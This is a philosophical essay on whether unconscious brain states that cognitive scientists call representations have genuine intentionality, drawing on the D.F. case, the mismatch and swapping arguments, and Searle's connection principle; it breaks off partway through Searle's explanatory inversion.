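# Subpersonal representation and genuine intentionality

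## What intentionality is, and what cognitive scientists mean by representation

A person who reaches for a cup uses vision in two ways. They consciously see the cup, its shape and its place on the table. Meanwhile, visual processing they are unaware of controls how wide their fingers open and how far their wrist turns. Psychologists and neuroscientists say that both the conscious experience and the states that guide the hand represent the cup. Philosophers disagree about whether "represent" means the same thing in both cases. The experience is about the cup, and some philosophers think this aboutness comes from consciousness. Some of them accept that the states guiding the hand represent the cup in a sense that is useful to science, but deny that those states are about anything. We can call this the separation view.

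Much of the evidence that the two uses of vision can be impaired separately comes from a patient known as D.F., who lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews her case. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes a test in which she reached for blocks of different widths. Healthy people open their finger and thumb as they reach, wider for wider blocks, with the maximum opening about three quarters of the way there. D.F. did the same. But when the experimenters asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, without reaching, her answers bore no relation to the block. Another patient, R.V., showed the opposite pattern, telling irregular flat objects apart but putting the fingers in the wrong places when picking them up.

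Milner and Melvyn Goodale explain the pattern by two pathways through the visual cortex. The ventral stream runs into the temporal lobe and serves recognition, memory and conscious perception, and the dorsal stream runs into the parietal lobe and guides action from moment to moment. The division is not clean. The streams exchange signals, D.F. also has some parietal damage, and *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition* cites newer findings that the dorsal stream also helps with recognising objects. Failing to report a width is also not quite the same as having no experience of it. Still, the philosophical dispute requires only that some unconscious states carry information about an object's width to the hand, and most parties to the dispute accept this.

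### The basic terms

Intentionality is the aboutness of mental states. The term is technical and has no special connection with intending to do something. A conscious thought that snow is white has intentionality, and so does a visual experience of a cup. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, fix the term's meaning by pointing to such cases, which people can notice in themselves, rather than by giving a definition. A mental state can be about something that doesn't exist, as when someone believes that Pegasus has wings.

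Other philosophers define intentionality differently. *Naturalizing intentionality*, a 2014 survey by Mendelovici and Bourget, describes a tradition that treats intentionality as something people posit in everyday psychology to explain behaviour, much as theorists posit an unseen cause. Bourget himself has tended to prefer a third definition, on which intentionality is a relation to propositions that does not require them to be true. The choice matters because, if examples from introspection fix the term, an unconscious state has intentionality only if it shares the nature of those examples, and whether it does is an open question. The separation view relies on this sense of the term.

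Content is what a state represents. The content of the thought that snow is white is that snow is white. The vehicle is whatever carries the content, which in the brain will be some state or pattern of activity. The sentences "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" are different vehicles, two strings of ink marks, with the same content. In D.F.'s case, a likely vehicle is activity in the anterior intraparietal area, a part of the dorsal stream that is strongly active when she grasps things. Its content would be something like the width of the block, though nothing in the vehicle has to be that wide.

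Phenomenal consciousness is the felt aspect of mental life. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, as there is when one is in pain, sees red or has déjà vu. Nearly everyone supposes that there is nothing it is like to have the widths of blocks registered in one's parietal cortex.

Two further notions, tracking and functional role, matter because scientists can study them without raising the subject of consciousness. Tracking, in Mendelovici and Bourget's account, is detecting, carrying information about or otherwise corresponding to things in the environment. A tree's rings track its age in this sense, and cells in the middle temporal area of the brain track the direction of motion. These cells respond more strongly to some directions than to others, so an observer can predict the direction from their response. A state's functional role is what causes it, what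 it causes, and how it interacts with other states in the system. Part of the role of the state that registers a block's width is that it arises from light on the retina and helps to set how wide the fingers open.

Everyone in the debate accepts that brain states track things and have functional roles. Proponents of tracking and functional role theories make the stronger claim that intentionality arises from these features. Many of them see no need to mention consciousness. Morgan and Piccinini, who think that cognitive neuroscience can explain intentionality, describe the mainstream representational theory they adopt as sidestepping consciousness altogether.

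### What scientists mean when they call a brain state a representation

Some writers use "representation" as a synonym for intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) observes. Scientists mostly mean something else by it, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to explain what. Neuroscientists support the claim that a neural response represents some feature of the world with findings that the paper sorts under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

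Their running example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Write $s$ for the feature of interest, ripeness, $r$ for the neural response, and $n$ for other features such as colour. The first three headings use two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H$ of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. The mutual information $I(s;r)$ measures how much of that uncertainty about one variable goes away once the other is known. Then

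- sensitivity is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes;
- specificity is $I(s;r)/H(r)$, the share of the variation in the response that ripeness accounts for;
- invariance is $1 - I(n;r\mid s)/H(r\mid s)$, which equals 1 when, with ripeness held fixed, colour makes no difference to the response.

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance can differ for the same response. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so that $H(s)$ is one bit, and the response takes four values equally often, two only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones, so that $H(r)$ is two bits. Whether the apple is ripe can always be inferred from the response, so sensitivity is 1. But ripeness accounts for only half of the response's variation, so specificity is 0.5. If colour determines which of the two "ripe" or two "unripe" values occurs, invariance to colour is 0. If random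 neural noise determines it, invariance to colour is 1.

If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a response that depends only on colour will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend varying colour and ripeness separately, for instance by using a kind of apple that can be green when ripe.

Functionality requires the brain to use the information a response carries. Activity that merely spills over from a neighbouring area might carry the same information without the brain using it. Because use is causal, the best evidence comes from intervening on the response. When experimenters electrically stimulated cells in monkeys' middle temporal area that favour one direction of motion, the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

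Sensitivity, specificity and invariance measure tracking, and functionality is part of functional role. None of the definitions refers to consciousness, so a response could score well on all four whether or not it was conscious. The framework covers only representations that carry information about how the world is, was or will be, and leaves out imaginings and goals.

It is less clear whether working scientists have anything this definite in mind. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 researchers and analysed the answers of 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. A very large majority agreed that cognition involves representations. Participants then read short descriptions of brain recordings, for example of an area that responds to faces, and rated ways of describing the activity. The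 neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain area "responds to" or "processes" the stimulus, or "carries information" about it. Their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree" when asked whether it "represents" the stimulus or is "about" it. Telling participants that the area fed into a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on how willing they were to call its activity a representation, which is in tension with the emphasis Pohl and colleagues place on use.

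Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may need reform or even elimination. Richmond (2023), in a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, replies that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The survey still makes it hard to claim that scientists who talk of representations thereby commit themselves to aboutness in the philosopher's sense, since many of them seem undecided.

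Usage also varies by field. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, Fallon, Ryan and their co-writers find that "representation" can mean anything from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that works in the absence of what it models. They suggest that cognitive scientists tend to posit representations as the things thinking operates on, while neuroscientists tend to mean that they can detect behaviourally relevant information in some group of cells. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, trace part of the difficulty to people learning what a representation is from maps, diagrams and sentences. Nobody reads a patch of cortex, so it is not obvious which features of a map carry over to it.

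### Phenomenal intentionality theory and the problem of unconscious states

Phenomenal intentionality theory reverses the order of explanation that tracking theories favour by starting from consciousness. On this theory, a person who has an experience with a certain reddish, cube-like character thereby represents a red cube, and needs no further link to the world. Phenomenal intentionality is intentionality that consists in phenomenal consciousness in this way.

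In *Phenomenal Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised May 2026), Bourget and Mendelovici distinguish three views about how much of the mind's intentionality is phenomenal. The weak thesis is that some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states. The moderate thesis is that every intentional state either is a phenomenal intentional state or is at least partly grounded in such states. The strong thesis is that every intentional state is a phenomenal intentional state. One thing grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, on many views, words mean what they do in virtue of what speakers intend to communicate. "Every" covers only states that actually exist, so even the strong thesis is compatible with merely possible minds that work differently.

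The strong thesis entails the moderate one. Most defenders of the approach accept the moderate thesis, and "phenomenal intentionality theory" without a qualifier usually refers to it. The weak thesis does not really amount to the theory, because it allows other intentional states to have nothing to do with consciousness.

The same two philosophers used different labels in their 2014 survey, where they called the moderate thesis "strong" and the strong thesis "extreme".

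| Thesis | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026 revision | Mendelovici and Bourget, 2014 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Some intentionality is phenomenal | weak | weak |
| All intentionality is phenomenal or derives at least partly from what is | moderate | strong |
| All intentionality is phenomenal | strong | extreme |

Cognitive science describes many unconscious states, and these are a problem for the moderate and strong theses. Early stages of vision register edges and contrasts before a person sees an object. The dorsal stream registers the width of a block that D.F. cannot report. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" may concern trips to see one's relatives or relatives who come to stay, and linguists explain the ambiguity by saying that hearers can assign the sentence two grammatical structures. Hearers are conscious of one meaning or the other, but hardly any are conscious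 of assigning a structure.

States like these seem to have content, because explanations that mention them specify what they represent, but they also seem to lack phenomenal consciousness. If having content means that they have intentionality, the strong thesis is false. The moderate thesis survives only if their intentionality somehow derives from conscious states, and it is hard to see how it would. Most of the unconscious states that cognitive science posits can never become conscious thoughts, unlike a belief one isn't currently thinking about, such as the belief that grass is green. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory "a nonstarter" on the grounds that much intentionality is plainly unconscious.

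Bourget and Mendelovici name three replies available to defenders of the theory. Eliminativists deny that the unconscious states are intentional. The separation view is a form of eliminativism on which the states still exist and are useful in science. Inflationists hold that the states are phenomenally conscious, although the person is not aware of this. Derivativists hold that the states are unconscious and intentional, and that they get their content at least partly from conscious states. A philosopher can give different replies for different states, and Bourget has suggested inflationism for some unconscious states and derivativism for others.

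## The case for separating representation from intentionality

People who hold the separation view agree that D.F.'s brain registers the width of a block, but deny that this makes any of its states about the width. Mendelovici and Bourget argue for this in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, and Mendelovici does so at greater length in a 2018 book, *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*. Their reasoning has four steps:

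1. "Intentionality" refers to a feature that people notice in their own conscious thoughts and visual experiences, and are tempted to describe with words like "about" and "represents". Any other state has intentionality only if it has a feature of the same kind.
2. The feature people notice in those cases is not tracking, functional role or a combination of them.
3. The representation that cognitive scientists attribute to unconscious states is nothing over and above tracking and functional role.
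4. So representation in cognitive science is a different kind of thing from intentionality.

The argument does not quite establish the separation view, because an unconscious state could have both representation and intentionality even if they are different kinds of thing, as a stone can have both a mass and a colour. Mendelovici excludes this possibility by relying on the strong thesis that all intentionality is phenomenal and on the assumption that the states in question are not conscious. Derivativists think that unconscious states get some intentionality from conscious ones, so they could accept all four steps and still reject the separation view.

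### Defining intentionality by example

Mendelovici wants to define intentionality by pointing to examples and asking what else is the same kind of thing, much as people could do with samples of water long before they knew its chemistry. *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward's review essay on her book, explains her distinction between a thought's superficial character and its deep nature. The superficial character of a thought that grass is green is that it seems to represent that grass is green. Its deep nature is what representing that consists in, which might be tracking, functional role, consciousness or something else. A person can know a thought's superficial character through introspection without knowing its deep nature.

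This definition does not by itself bias the argument against tracking theorists, although Stratman (2021) worries about bias in a review with the same title as the book, *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*. If conscious thoughts turned out to be about things because they track them, the state that guides D.F.'s hand would have intentionality too, even though nobody can introspect it. The argument would then depend entirely on step 2.

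The choice of examples does matter for other states, such as standing beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them. Mendelovici and Bourget leave these out of the defining examples because nobody can observe them as directly as a passing thought. They argue that a standing belief is at most a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts, and that a disposition to do something differs in nature from doing it. They conclude that standing beliefs lack intentionality. They admit that if they had included standing beliefs among the defining examples, their view would probably have implied that these beliefs have intentionality derived from conscious thoughts.

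Someone could go further and include the state that guides D.F.'s hand. The definition would then pick out whatever that state shares with a conscious experience of width, and tracking would be a good candidate. Mendelovici and Bourget start with conscious cases because they think one should define a thing from the instances one can observe most directly. This seems right as far as it goes, since researchers infer what the dorsal stream represents rather than observe it. But a philosopher who thinks of intentionality as something people posit to explain behaviour has no reason to give introspection this priority.

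The definition also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the examples share a single nature. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and a thought about snow and a visual experience of a cup could likewise be about things for different reasons.

### The mismatch argument

Mendelovici and Bourget set two requirements for a theory of intentionality, according to *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, which disputes their low opinion of naturalistic theories. The theory must be right about what particular states represent, and whatever it proposes as the basis of intentionality must be enough to produce intentionality. The mismatch argument concerns the first requirement.

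According to a tracking theory, a visual experience of red represents whatever it tracks. Mendelovici and Bourget use "redness" for the vivid, striking, warm quality that people seem to see on the surfaces of red things. The visual system tracks a different property, such as a surface's disposition to reflect mainly light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres, which they call EM650. Their argument does not depend on whether EM650 is exactly the right candidate.

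Properties themselves have properties, which philosophers call higher-order properties. EM650 is dispositional, because having it is a matter of what a surface would do if light fell on it. Redness seems to be categorical, a matter of how the surface already is. By Leibniz's law, if redness $R$ and the reflectance property $E$ are one property, they have all the same higher-order properties:

$$R = E \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every } H,\; H(R) \text{ if and only if } H(E).$$

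EM650 is a dispositional property and redness is not, so they are different properties. The experience represents redness but tracks EM650, so it does not represent what it tracks.

A tracking theorist can't easily answer that the experience tracks redness itself. On most tracking theories, a state can track only properties that something has or has had, and nothing in physics suggests that the surfaces of tomatoes are red in this sense. Mendelovici accepts that nothing has ever been red in this sense, and she treats moods in the same way. On her account, the felt quality of grief is a property that grief represents and that nothing has ever had. Woodward finds this view tolerable for colours but hard to believe about moods.

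Mendelovici and Bourget point out other mismatches in their survey of tracking theories. Purple looks like a mixture of two hues while blue looks like a single hue, but nothing in the structure of reflectances corresponds to this difference. They also cite the philosopher Adam Pautz's example of the sweetener aspartame, which tastes very different from some of its stereoisomers (molecules with the same atoms bonded in the same order but arranged differently in space), although they are chemically very similar. Conversely, a wide variety of compounds taste bitter. In their view, behaviour supports the same conclusion as introspection. A person who sees a particular shade of blue cannot infer anything about reflectance from the experience, and does not act as if the experience attributed such a complicated property to the object.

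### Could redness and the reflectance property be the same?

One reply is that redness and EM650 are a single property that people represent under two modes of presentation. Ancient astronomers likewise had two names for Venus, "Hesperus" for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Physicalists often say something similar about pain and the brain state that underlies it.

Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the two cases differ. The usual arguments against physicalism start from our inability to infer what pain feels like from the physical facts alone. Two modes of presentation might explain that inability, because a person who knows one thing under two names may not realise that the names refer to the same thing. But two modes of presentation cannot explain away a difference in properties, since Hesperus and Phosphorus would be two planets if only one of them had a moon.

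The tracking theorist can then deny that the properties differ, by saying either that redness is dispositional or that EM650 is vivid and warm. Mendelovici and Bourget agree that this reply is consistent, but they see no reason to accept it apart from a wish to save the theory. In their survey, they add that if modes of presentation account for the qualities people find in experience, the tracked property no longer helps to explain content as people understand it.

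The strength of this argument depends on which higher-order property one chooses. Whether something is vivid or striking seems to depend on how it affects observers, and a reflectance property could affect them in that way. Being dispositional is a better test, but then introspection has to reveal that redness is not a disposition, rather than merely fail to reveal that it is one. Water does not look as if it consists of molecules, and this is no evidence that it doesn't. Mendelovici does think introspection reveals that colours are not dispositions. In a passage that Stratman quotes, she describes the colour represented by one's experience of a blue sky as simple, primitive and non-dispositional. A tracking theorist may reasonably doubt that introspection is so informative.

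The comparisons of hues and tastes are better evidence, because they depend on judgements of similarity that people make easily and mostly agree on. Tracking theorists could respond by choosing another tracked property, such as a surface's disposition to cause certain psychological states in observers. The structure of that property might well match that of the hues. Mendelovici objects that colours do not look like relations between surfaces and observers.

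Another limit of the argument, which matters more for D.F., is that width does not seem to produce a mismatch. When a person sees how wide a block is, the property they consciously experience seems to be the same one that their visual system tracks. Mendelovici and Bourget claim only that there are large classes of mismatches, and their examples are colours, temperatures, tastes and values. Extending the argument from these to all conscious intentionality requires assuming that an experience of width is about width for the same kind of reason that an experience of red is about red. If conscious intentionality has a single nature, one clear mismatch shows that this nature is not tracking. If it has more than one, conscious experiences of shape and size could be tracking states, and so could the unconscious states that most resemble them.

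Mendelovici has an argument that would cover width as well. She sees the mismatches as a symptom of what she calls the "Real Problem", which is that tracking relations and functional roles are the wrong kind of thing to produce any intentionality, even where theories based on them predict the right contents. The reasoning behind such worries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear how merely tracking something could let a person notice it in introspection, reason with it or entertain it in thought, whereas it seems inconceivable that someone could have a reddish experience without thereby representing redness. This argument is broader than the one from colour but weaker, because it rests on what people find intelligible. A tracking theorist will reply that a state's functional role, rather than tracking alone, is supposed to make a property available for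 reasoning.

### The swapping argument

The swapping argument is an objection to functional role theories. In its simplest form, it assumes a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine into sentences as words do. Functional role theorists hold that the causal relations among these inner sentences determine what they mean. For instance, one inner sentence might cause another exactly when the content of the first entails the content of the second. Mendelovici and Bourget, adapting a method Hilary Putnam published in 1981, argue that the causal relations would then fix only the logical relations among contents, and that these logical relations do not determine the contents themselves.

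Suppose someone's inner language contains two names, *a* and *b*, and a predicate *F*. On the original interpretation, *a* refers to a cup, *b* refers to a spoon, and *F* means "is ceramic". The cup is ceramic and the spoon is steel. Now suppose we exchange the cup and the spoon everywhere in the interpretation.

| | Original interpretation | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| *a* refers to | the cup | the spoon |
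| *b* refers to | the spoon | the cup |
| Of these two objects, *F* applies to | the cup | the spoon |
| The sentence *Fa* is | true | true |
| The sentence *Fb* is | false | false |

The same exchange works for a language of any size. Let $\pi$ swap the cup and the spoon and leave every other object alone. The reinterpretation applies $\pi$ to each name's referent and to every object that each predicate applies to. For any name $n$ and predicate $P$, the object that $n$ originally referred to falls under the original $P$ if and only if its replacement falls under the reinterpreted $P$. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not", "and", "all" and "some", because $\pi$ matches the objects one to one. Predicates that relate several objects, such as "is next to", work in the same way.

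To bring in entailment, Mendelovici and Bourget treat a symbol's meaning as its intension, a rule that gives what the symbol applies to in each possible world. They make the exchange in one world and leave the intensions unchanged in all the others. Every sentence keeps its truth value in every world. One sentence entails another when there is no world in which the first is true and the second false, so every entailment also survives. If the original interpretation fitted the causal facts, the new one fits them too. Yet *a* now refers to a spoon, and *F* applies to a steel spoon and not to a ceramic cup. Swapping more objects can make the new interpretation differ from the old one as much as one likes.

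The exchange changes what the names and predicates mean, but not which worlds make a whole sentence true. Identifying the content of a thought with the set of worlds where it is true would not save the functional role theory, because entailment depends only on which sets of worlds contain which others. One could also swap whole worlds, which would change the truth conditions of sentences but preserve every entailment.

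One might instead let causal roles fix how probable one content makes another, and a swap might not preserve these relations. Mendelovici and Bourget concede this, but doubt that there are objective probabilities connecting arbitrary propositions. David Lewis gave a different answer to Putnam's original argument. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if it assigns natural ones. After the swap, *F* means something like "is ceramic, except that in one world the cup and the spoon trade places", which is a very unnatural property. Lewis's proposal would therefore rule out the swapped interpretation without mentioning consciousness, but it does so by adding a naturalness requirement to functional role.

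The simplest addition is tracking. If *a* refers to the cup partly because the cup causes the person to use *a*, the spoon can't take the cup's place. Mendelovici and Bourget do not deny that tracking could supply determinate contents, but they object that some of these would be the wrong ones, since a theory that uses tracking to fix the contents of colour experiences faces the colour mismatch again. Their case against a theory that combines tracking with functional role therefore depends mainly on the mismatch argument rather than the swapping argument.

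A combined theory might also avoid the mismatch argument. It could use tracking only for contents with no apparent mismatch, such as shapes, positions and particular objects, and explain colour contents by their functional relations to these and to each other. Mendelovici and Bourget's claim that tracking "sometimes" gives the wrong content does not rule out such a theory. They would need the broader claim that tracking cannot produce intentionality at all.

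D.F.'s grip is a case in which tracking prevents a swap. If we exchange wide blocks for narrow ones when interpreting the state that registers their width, we get that state's causes and effects wrong.

### Do conscious states have determinate contents?

The swapping argument would be much less useful to the separation view if conscious thoughts were equally indeterminate, but Horgan and Tienson (2002) say they are not. Their example comes from W. V. Quine, who observed that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and doubted that anything settles which a speaker means. They reply that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. They conclude that there is a fact about which thought a person is having, and that the person can tell which it is.

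Horgan and Tienson give two reasons to doubt that the difference comes only from the words that run through the thinker's head. First, some thoughts have no words. A person working in a garage can reach for a tool that is out of sight, conscious that it is in the cabinet, while talking to a friend about philosophy. Second, a sentence like "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same on both readings, but they say that understanding it feels different on each.

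Even if the two rabbit thoughts feel different, it does not follow that the feeling gives them their contents. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that felt character and content would have to vary together in the right way, and that the arguments have not shown that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Wilson tried the experiment on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed images of a televised speech. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed nothing distinctive. If he described this correctly, a thought can keep its content while its felt character changes. Several felt characters could still each fix the same content, but the change makes it harder to find the one that is doing so.

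The most detailed criticism comes from Pautz, who is broadly sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013), he responds to a 2007 argument by George Graham, Horgan and Tienson. They hold that there are determinate facts about what people think and that the physical facts do not fix them, so a special felt character of thought, over and above imagery and sensation, must fix them. Pautz objects that they have neither shown that physicalist accounts of determinacy fail in principle nor examined those accounts one by one. They also do not address the possibility that sensory experience, together with functional role, is enough. To exclude it, they would have to show that thoughts would be much less determinate in a community exactly like ours in its physical makeup and sensory experiences but without any special feeling of thinking.

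Arithmetic shows why the special feeling may not help. A person's dispositions cover only sums small enough to compute. Infinitely many functions match addition on all of these sums but differ on larger numbers, so the dispositions do not seem to settle which function the person means by "plus". Galen Strawson, whom Pautz quotes, answers that the experience of thinking can settle it: "It just can." This asserts that there is a solution without explaining how it works. It is hard to see what in the experience of thinking that two and two make four could concern numbers too large for anyone to add.

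Perception gives the phenomenal theory a better case. Experiences of a cup and a spoon present different shapes, so the swap would be noticeable. Horgan and Tienson do not claim that experience alone picks out a particular object. They imagine two people with exactly similar experiences of a picture hanging crooked on a wall. In one sense, both experiences are accurate under the same condition, that there is a crooked picture in front of the person. But which picture each person sees depends on their surroundings. White's *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* describes earlier claims that phenomenal theories solve the determinacy problem as "largely programmatic" and tries to make them more specific. White argues that attention, and the principles by which people see separate elements as a group, alter what an experience is like and so help determine what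 it represents.

Mendelovici and Bourget are cautious about how much content thoughts have. A philosopher may use the word "supervene" in conversation with just a rough sense of it in mind, and give the full definition only when asked. On their view, the rough sense is the thought's intentional content. The philosopher is disposed to ascribe the definition to the thought, but that disposition is not intentionality. This fits their strict use of "intentionality", but it means that many conscious thoughts have much thinner contents than people suppose. They can still maintain, as they do, that a little indeterminacy in thought is believable and that the massive indeterminacy of the swapped interpretations is not.

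A defender of the separation view need not accept a special feeling of thinking. Pautz himself proposes that sensory experience is the source of all determinate intentionality, and that its intentionality does not reduce to physical facts. That would support step 2 just as well. Whichever kind of experience one relies on, the argument from determinacy implies that physicalism about the mind is false. If consciousness fixes content and the physical facts do not, then the physical facts do not fix consciousness either. The colour mismatch does not directly imply that physicalism is false.

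### What the separation view leaves to cognitive science

Step 3 concerns what scientists attribute to a state when they call it a representation. Mendelovici and Bourget say that scientific notions of representation are arguably based on tracking or functional roles, or else that scientists presume these notions pick out nothing more than tracking or functional roles. The measures that Pohl and colleagues describe fit this claim well. But some scientists may mean real aboutness when they say "represents", and think that aboutness is a kind of tracking. If step 2 is right, these scientists are mistaken about aboutness, but that doesn't affect their findings about what brain states track and do.

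Holders of the view accept that

- unconscious states track things and have functional roles;
- these features can serve many explanatory purposes;
- useful notions of representation can be based on them;
- it can be fruitful to treat unconscious states as if they represented certain contents.

Proponents of the separation deny only that subpersonal representation is the same kind of thing as the aboutness of a conscious thought. Mendelovici calls it "TR-representation", a term that, according to Woodward, she applies after sorting nonconscious states into four groups. Personal states belong to the whole person, subpersonal states belong to parts or processes of the person, and occurrent states are active at the time.

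| Nonconscious state | Example | Mendelovici's account |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, standing | believing that the Acropolis is in Athens | not intentional; a disposition to accept that one represents this |
| Subpersonal, standing | rules of grammar, assumptions built into vision | TR-representation at most |
| Subpersonal, occurrent | information processing in early vision | TR-representation at most |
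| Personal, occurrent | perception while driving "on autopilot" | probably conscious and intentional, although the person is not aware of it |

Mendelovici and Bourget call their view conciliatory because they take the disagreement to be about the nature of conscious intentionality. A neuroscientist could accept it without withdrawing any claim about what cells in the dorsal stream respond to or how they affect the hand. Derivativists usually want to respect cognitive science too, but Mendelovici thinks they depart from it further than she does. Her claim has some merit, since vision scientists do not normally suppose that the content of an early visual state depends on a conscious thought.

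Speech perception gives some reason to doubt the separation. Woodward describes experiments in which people heard a sentence with one speech sound obscured. When the sentence was "It was found that the *eel was on the axle", where the asterisk marks the obscured sound, they reported hearing "wheel". When the last word was "orange", they reported "peel". Something like an inference from the meaning of the sentence seems to have supplied the missing sound before the listeners were conscious of a word, and a person could go through the same inference consciously. It is natural to conclude that both processes involve the same contents.

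Woodward uses the example against Mendelovici's account of standing beliefs, but thinks a phenomenal theory can survive it. He suggests that conscious thinking leaves behind neural structures that encode its contents and imitate its inferences. A defender of the separation view could accept that these structures imitate conscious inferences but deny that they are about wheels or oranges. The unconscious process would then have a functional role much like that of conscious reasoning, and that role alone would explain what people heard.

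According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham, Horgan and Tienson also emphasised in 2007 how much the denial of unconscious intentionality has in common with cognitive science. They don't fully agree with Mendelovici, because Horgan has claimed, in work with each of the other two, that at least some subpersonal states have a non-phenomenal kind of intentionality. Other philosophers are stricter than Mendelovici. Voltolini (2024) argues in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental* that subpersonal states without phenomenal awareness are not even mental. John Searle held that a state has intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so, and he presented this view as conflicting with cognitive science.

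## Searle's stricter view of unconscious processes

Searle defended this position in a 1990 article, *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, and at greater length in a 1992 book, *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He thought cognitive scientists were mistaken to posit unconscious rules and inferences that nobody could ever become conscious of. His argument starts from the fact that people always think about a thing in some particular way. Unlike the mismatch argument, it doesn't involve colours.

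### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

Searle compares three sentences about thirst. When a person says "I am thirsty" and it is true, they have a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, because the feeling is about drinking no matter how anyone describes it. A French sentence can also mean that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is real but derived. Someone who says that their lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively. The lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty, and Searle insists that this "as-if intentionality" is not a kind of intentionality.

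Searle argues that anyone who gives up this distinction will have to say that everything has a mind. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were working out the easiest route. This is a good objection to the view that anything that behaves as if it had a mind has one. It is less effective against tracking theorists, who require more than that. D.F.'s brain contains a state that registers the width of a block and helps set her grip, but nothing in a stream registers the slope and then steers the water.

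### The argument for the connection principle

In slightly condensed form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some unconscious states have intrinsic intentionality. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
2. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape, which is the particular way in which it represents its object.
3. No facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, amount to an aspectual shape.
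4. While a mental state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurons and what they are doing.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only because it is able to cause a conscious state with that shape.

Searle calls the conclusion the connection principle. In his own wording, every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness.

The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" illustrate step 2. Someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, because the two beliefs present Venus in different ways. A person can also want water without wanting H₂O. Searle adds that the aspectual shape has to matter to the person who has the state, and is not just a convenient description for an observer.

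In support of step 3, Searle points out that anyone looking for water is also looking for H₂O, so the person's behavior alone does not determine whether they want water or H₂O. Asking them doesn't help, because their answers depend on what they mean by "water" and "H₂O". Searle uses an argument of Quine's to conclude that if a creature had no consciousness at all, there would be no fact about whether it meant a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, so more evidence could not settle the question. A scientist with a perfect brain scanner might work out from the firing of someone's neurons that they want water. But the scientist would have to rely on a law linking that pattern of firing to that desire, so a description of the firing is not yet a description of the desire.

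Searle compares unconscious beliefs to poison. The contents of a bottle are poison because of what they would do to someone who drank them, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, the sleeper's belief about Denver is a brain state that can produce a conscious thought about Denver. It keeps this capacity even if repression or brain damage prevents the thought. Searle calls such states "shallow unconscious". A "deep unconscious" state would be one that could not become conscious even in principle, and he concludes that no such state has intentionality.

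Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but thinks the argument for it fails. Searle holds that neural activity is always causally sufficient for a person's mental states. If step 3 means only that neural facts do not logically entail an aspectual shape, then neurons might still cause an unconscious state to have one, as they do for conscious states, with no need to appeal to consciousness. If it means that neurons can never cause a state to have an aspectual shape, then conscious thoughts don't have one either. Searle could say that only the neural activity underlying unconscious states is insufficient, but that would assume what he was supposed to prove.

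Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, raises a related difficulty for Searle. Tracking theorists hope to explain aspectual shape by the relations neurons have to things outside the head. Searle can answer that these relations do not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, but he does not explain how a conscious thought distinguishes them. If it does so through some subtle natural relation between brain and rabbits, an unconscious state might have that relation too. Otherwise, Kriegel argues, naturalism about the mind is false. Searle can't comfortably accept this because he considers himself a naturalist.

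### Replacing unconscious rules with mechanisms

Searle compares cognitive science with botany before Darwin. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to survive. Biologists now give two explanations that mention no goal. The hormone auxin makes the leaves turn, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival is now treated as an effect of the behaviour rather than its aim. Searle wants cognitive scientists to make the same change, which he calls an inversion of explanation, wherever they posit deep unconscious states.

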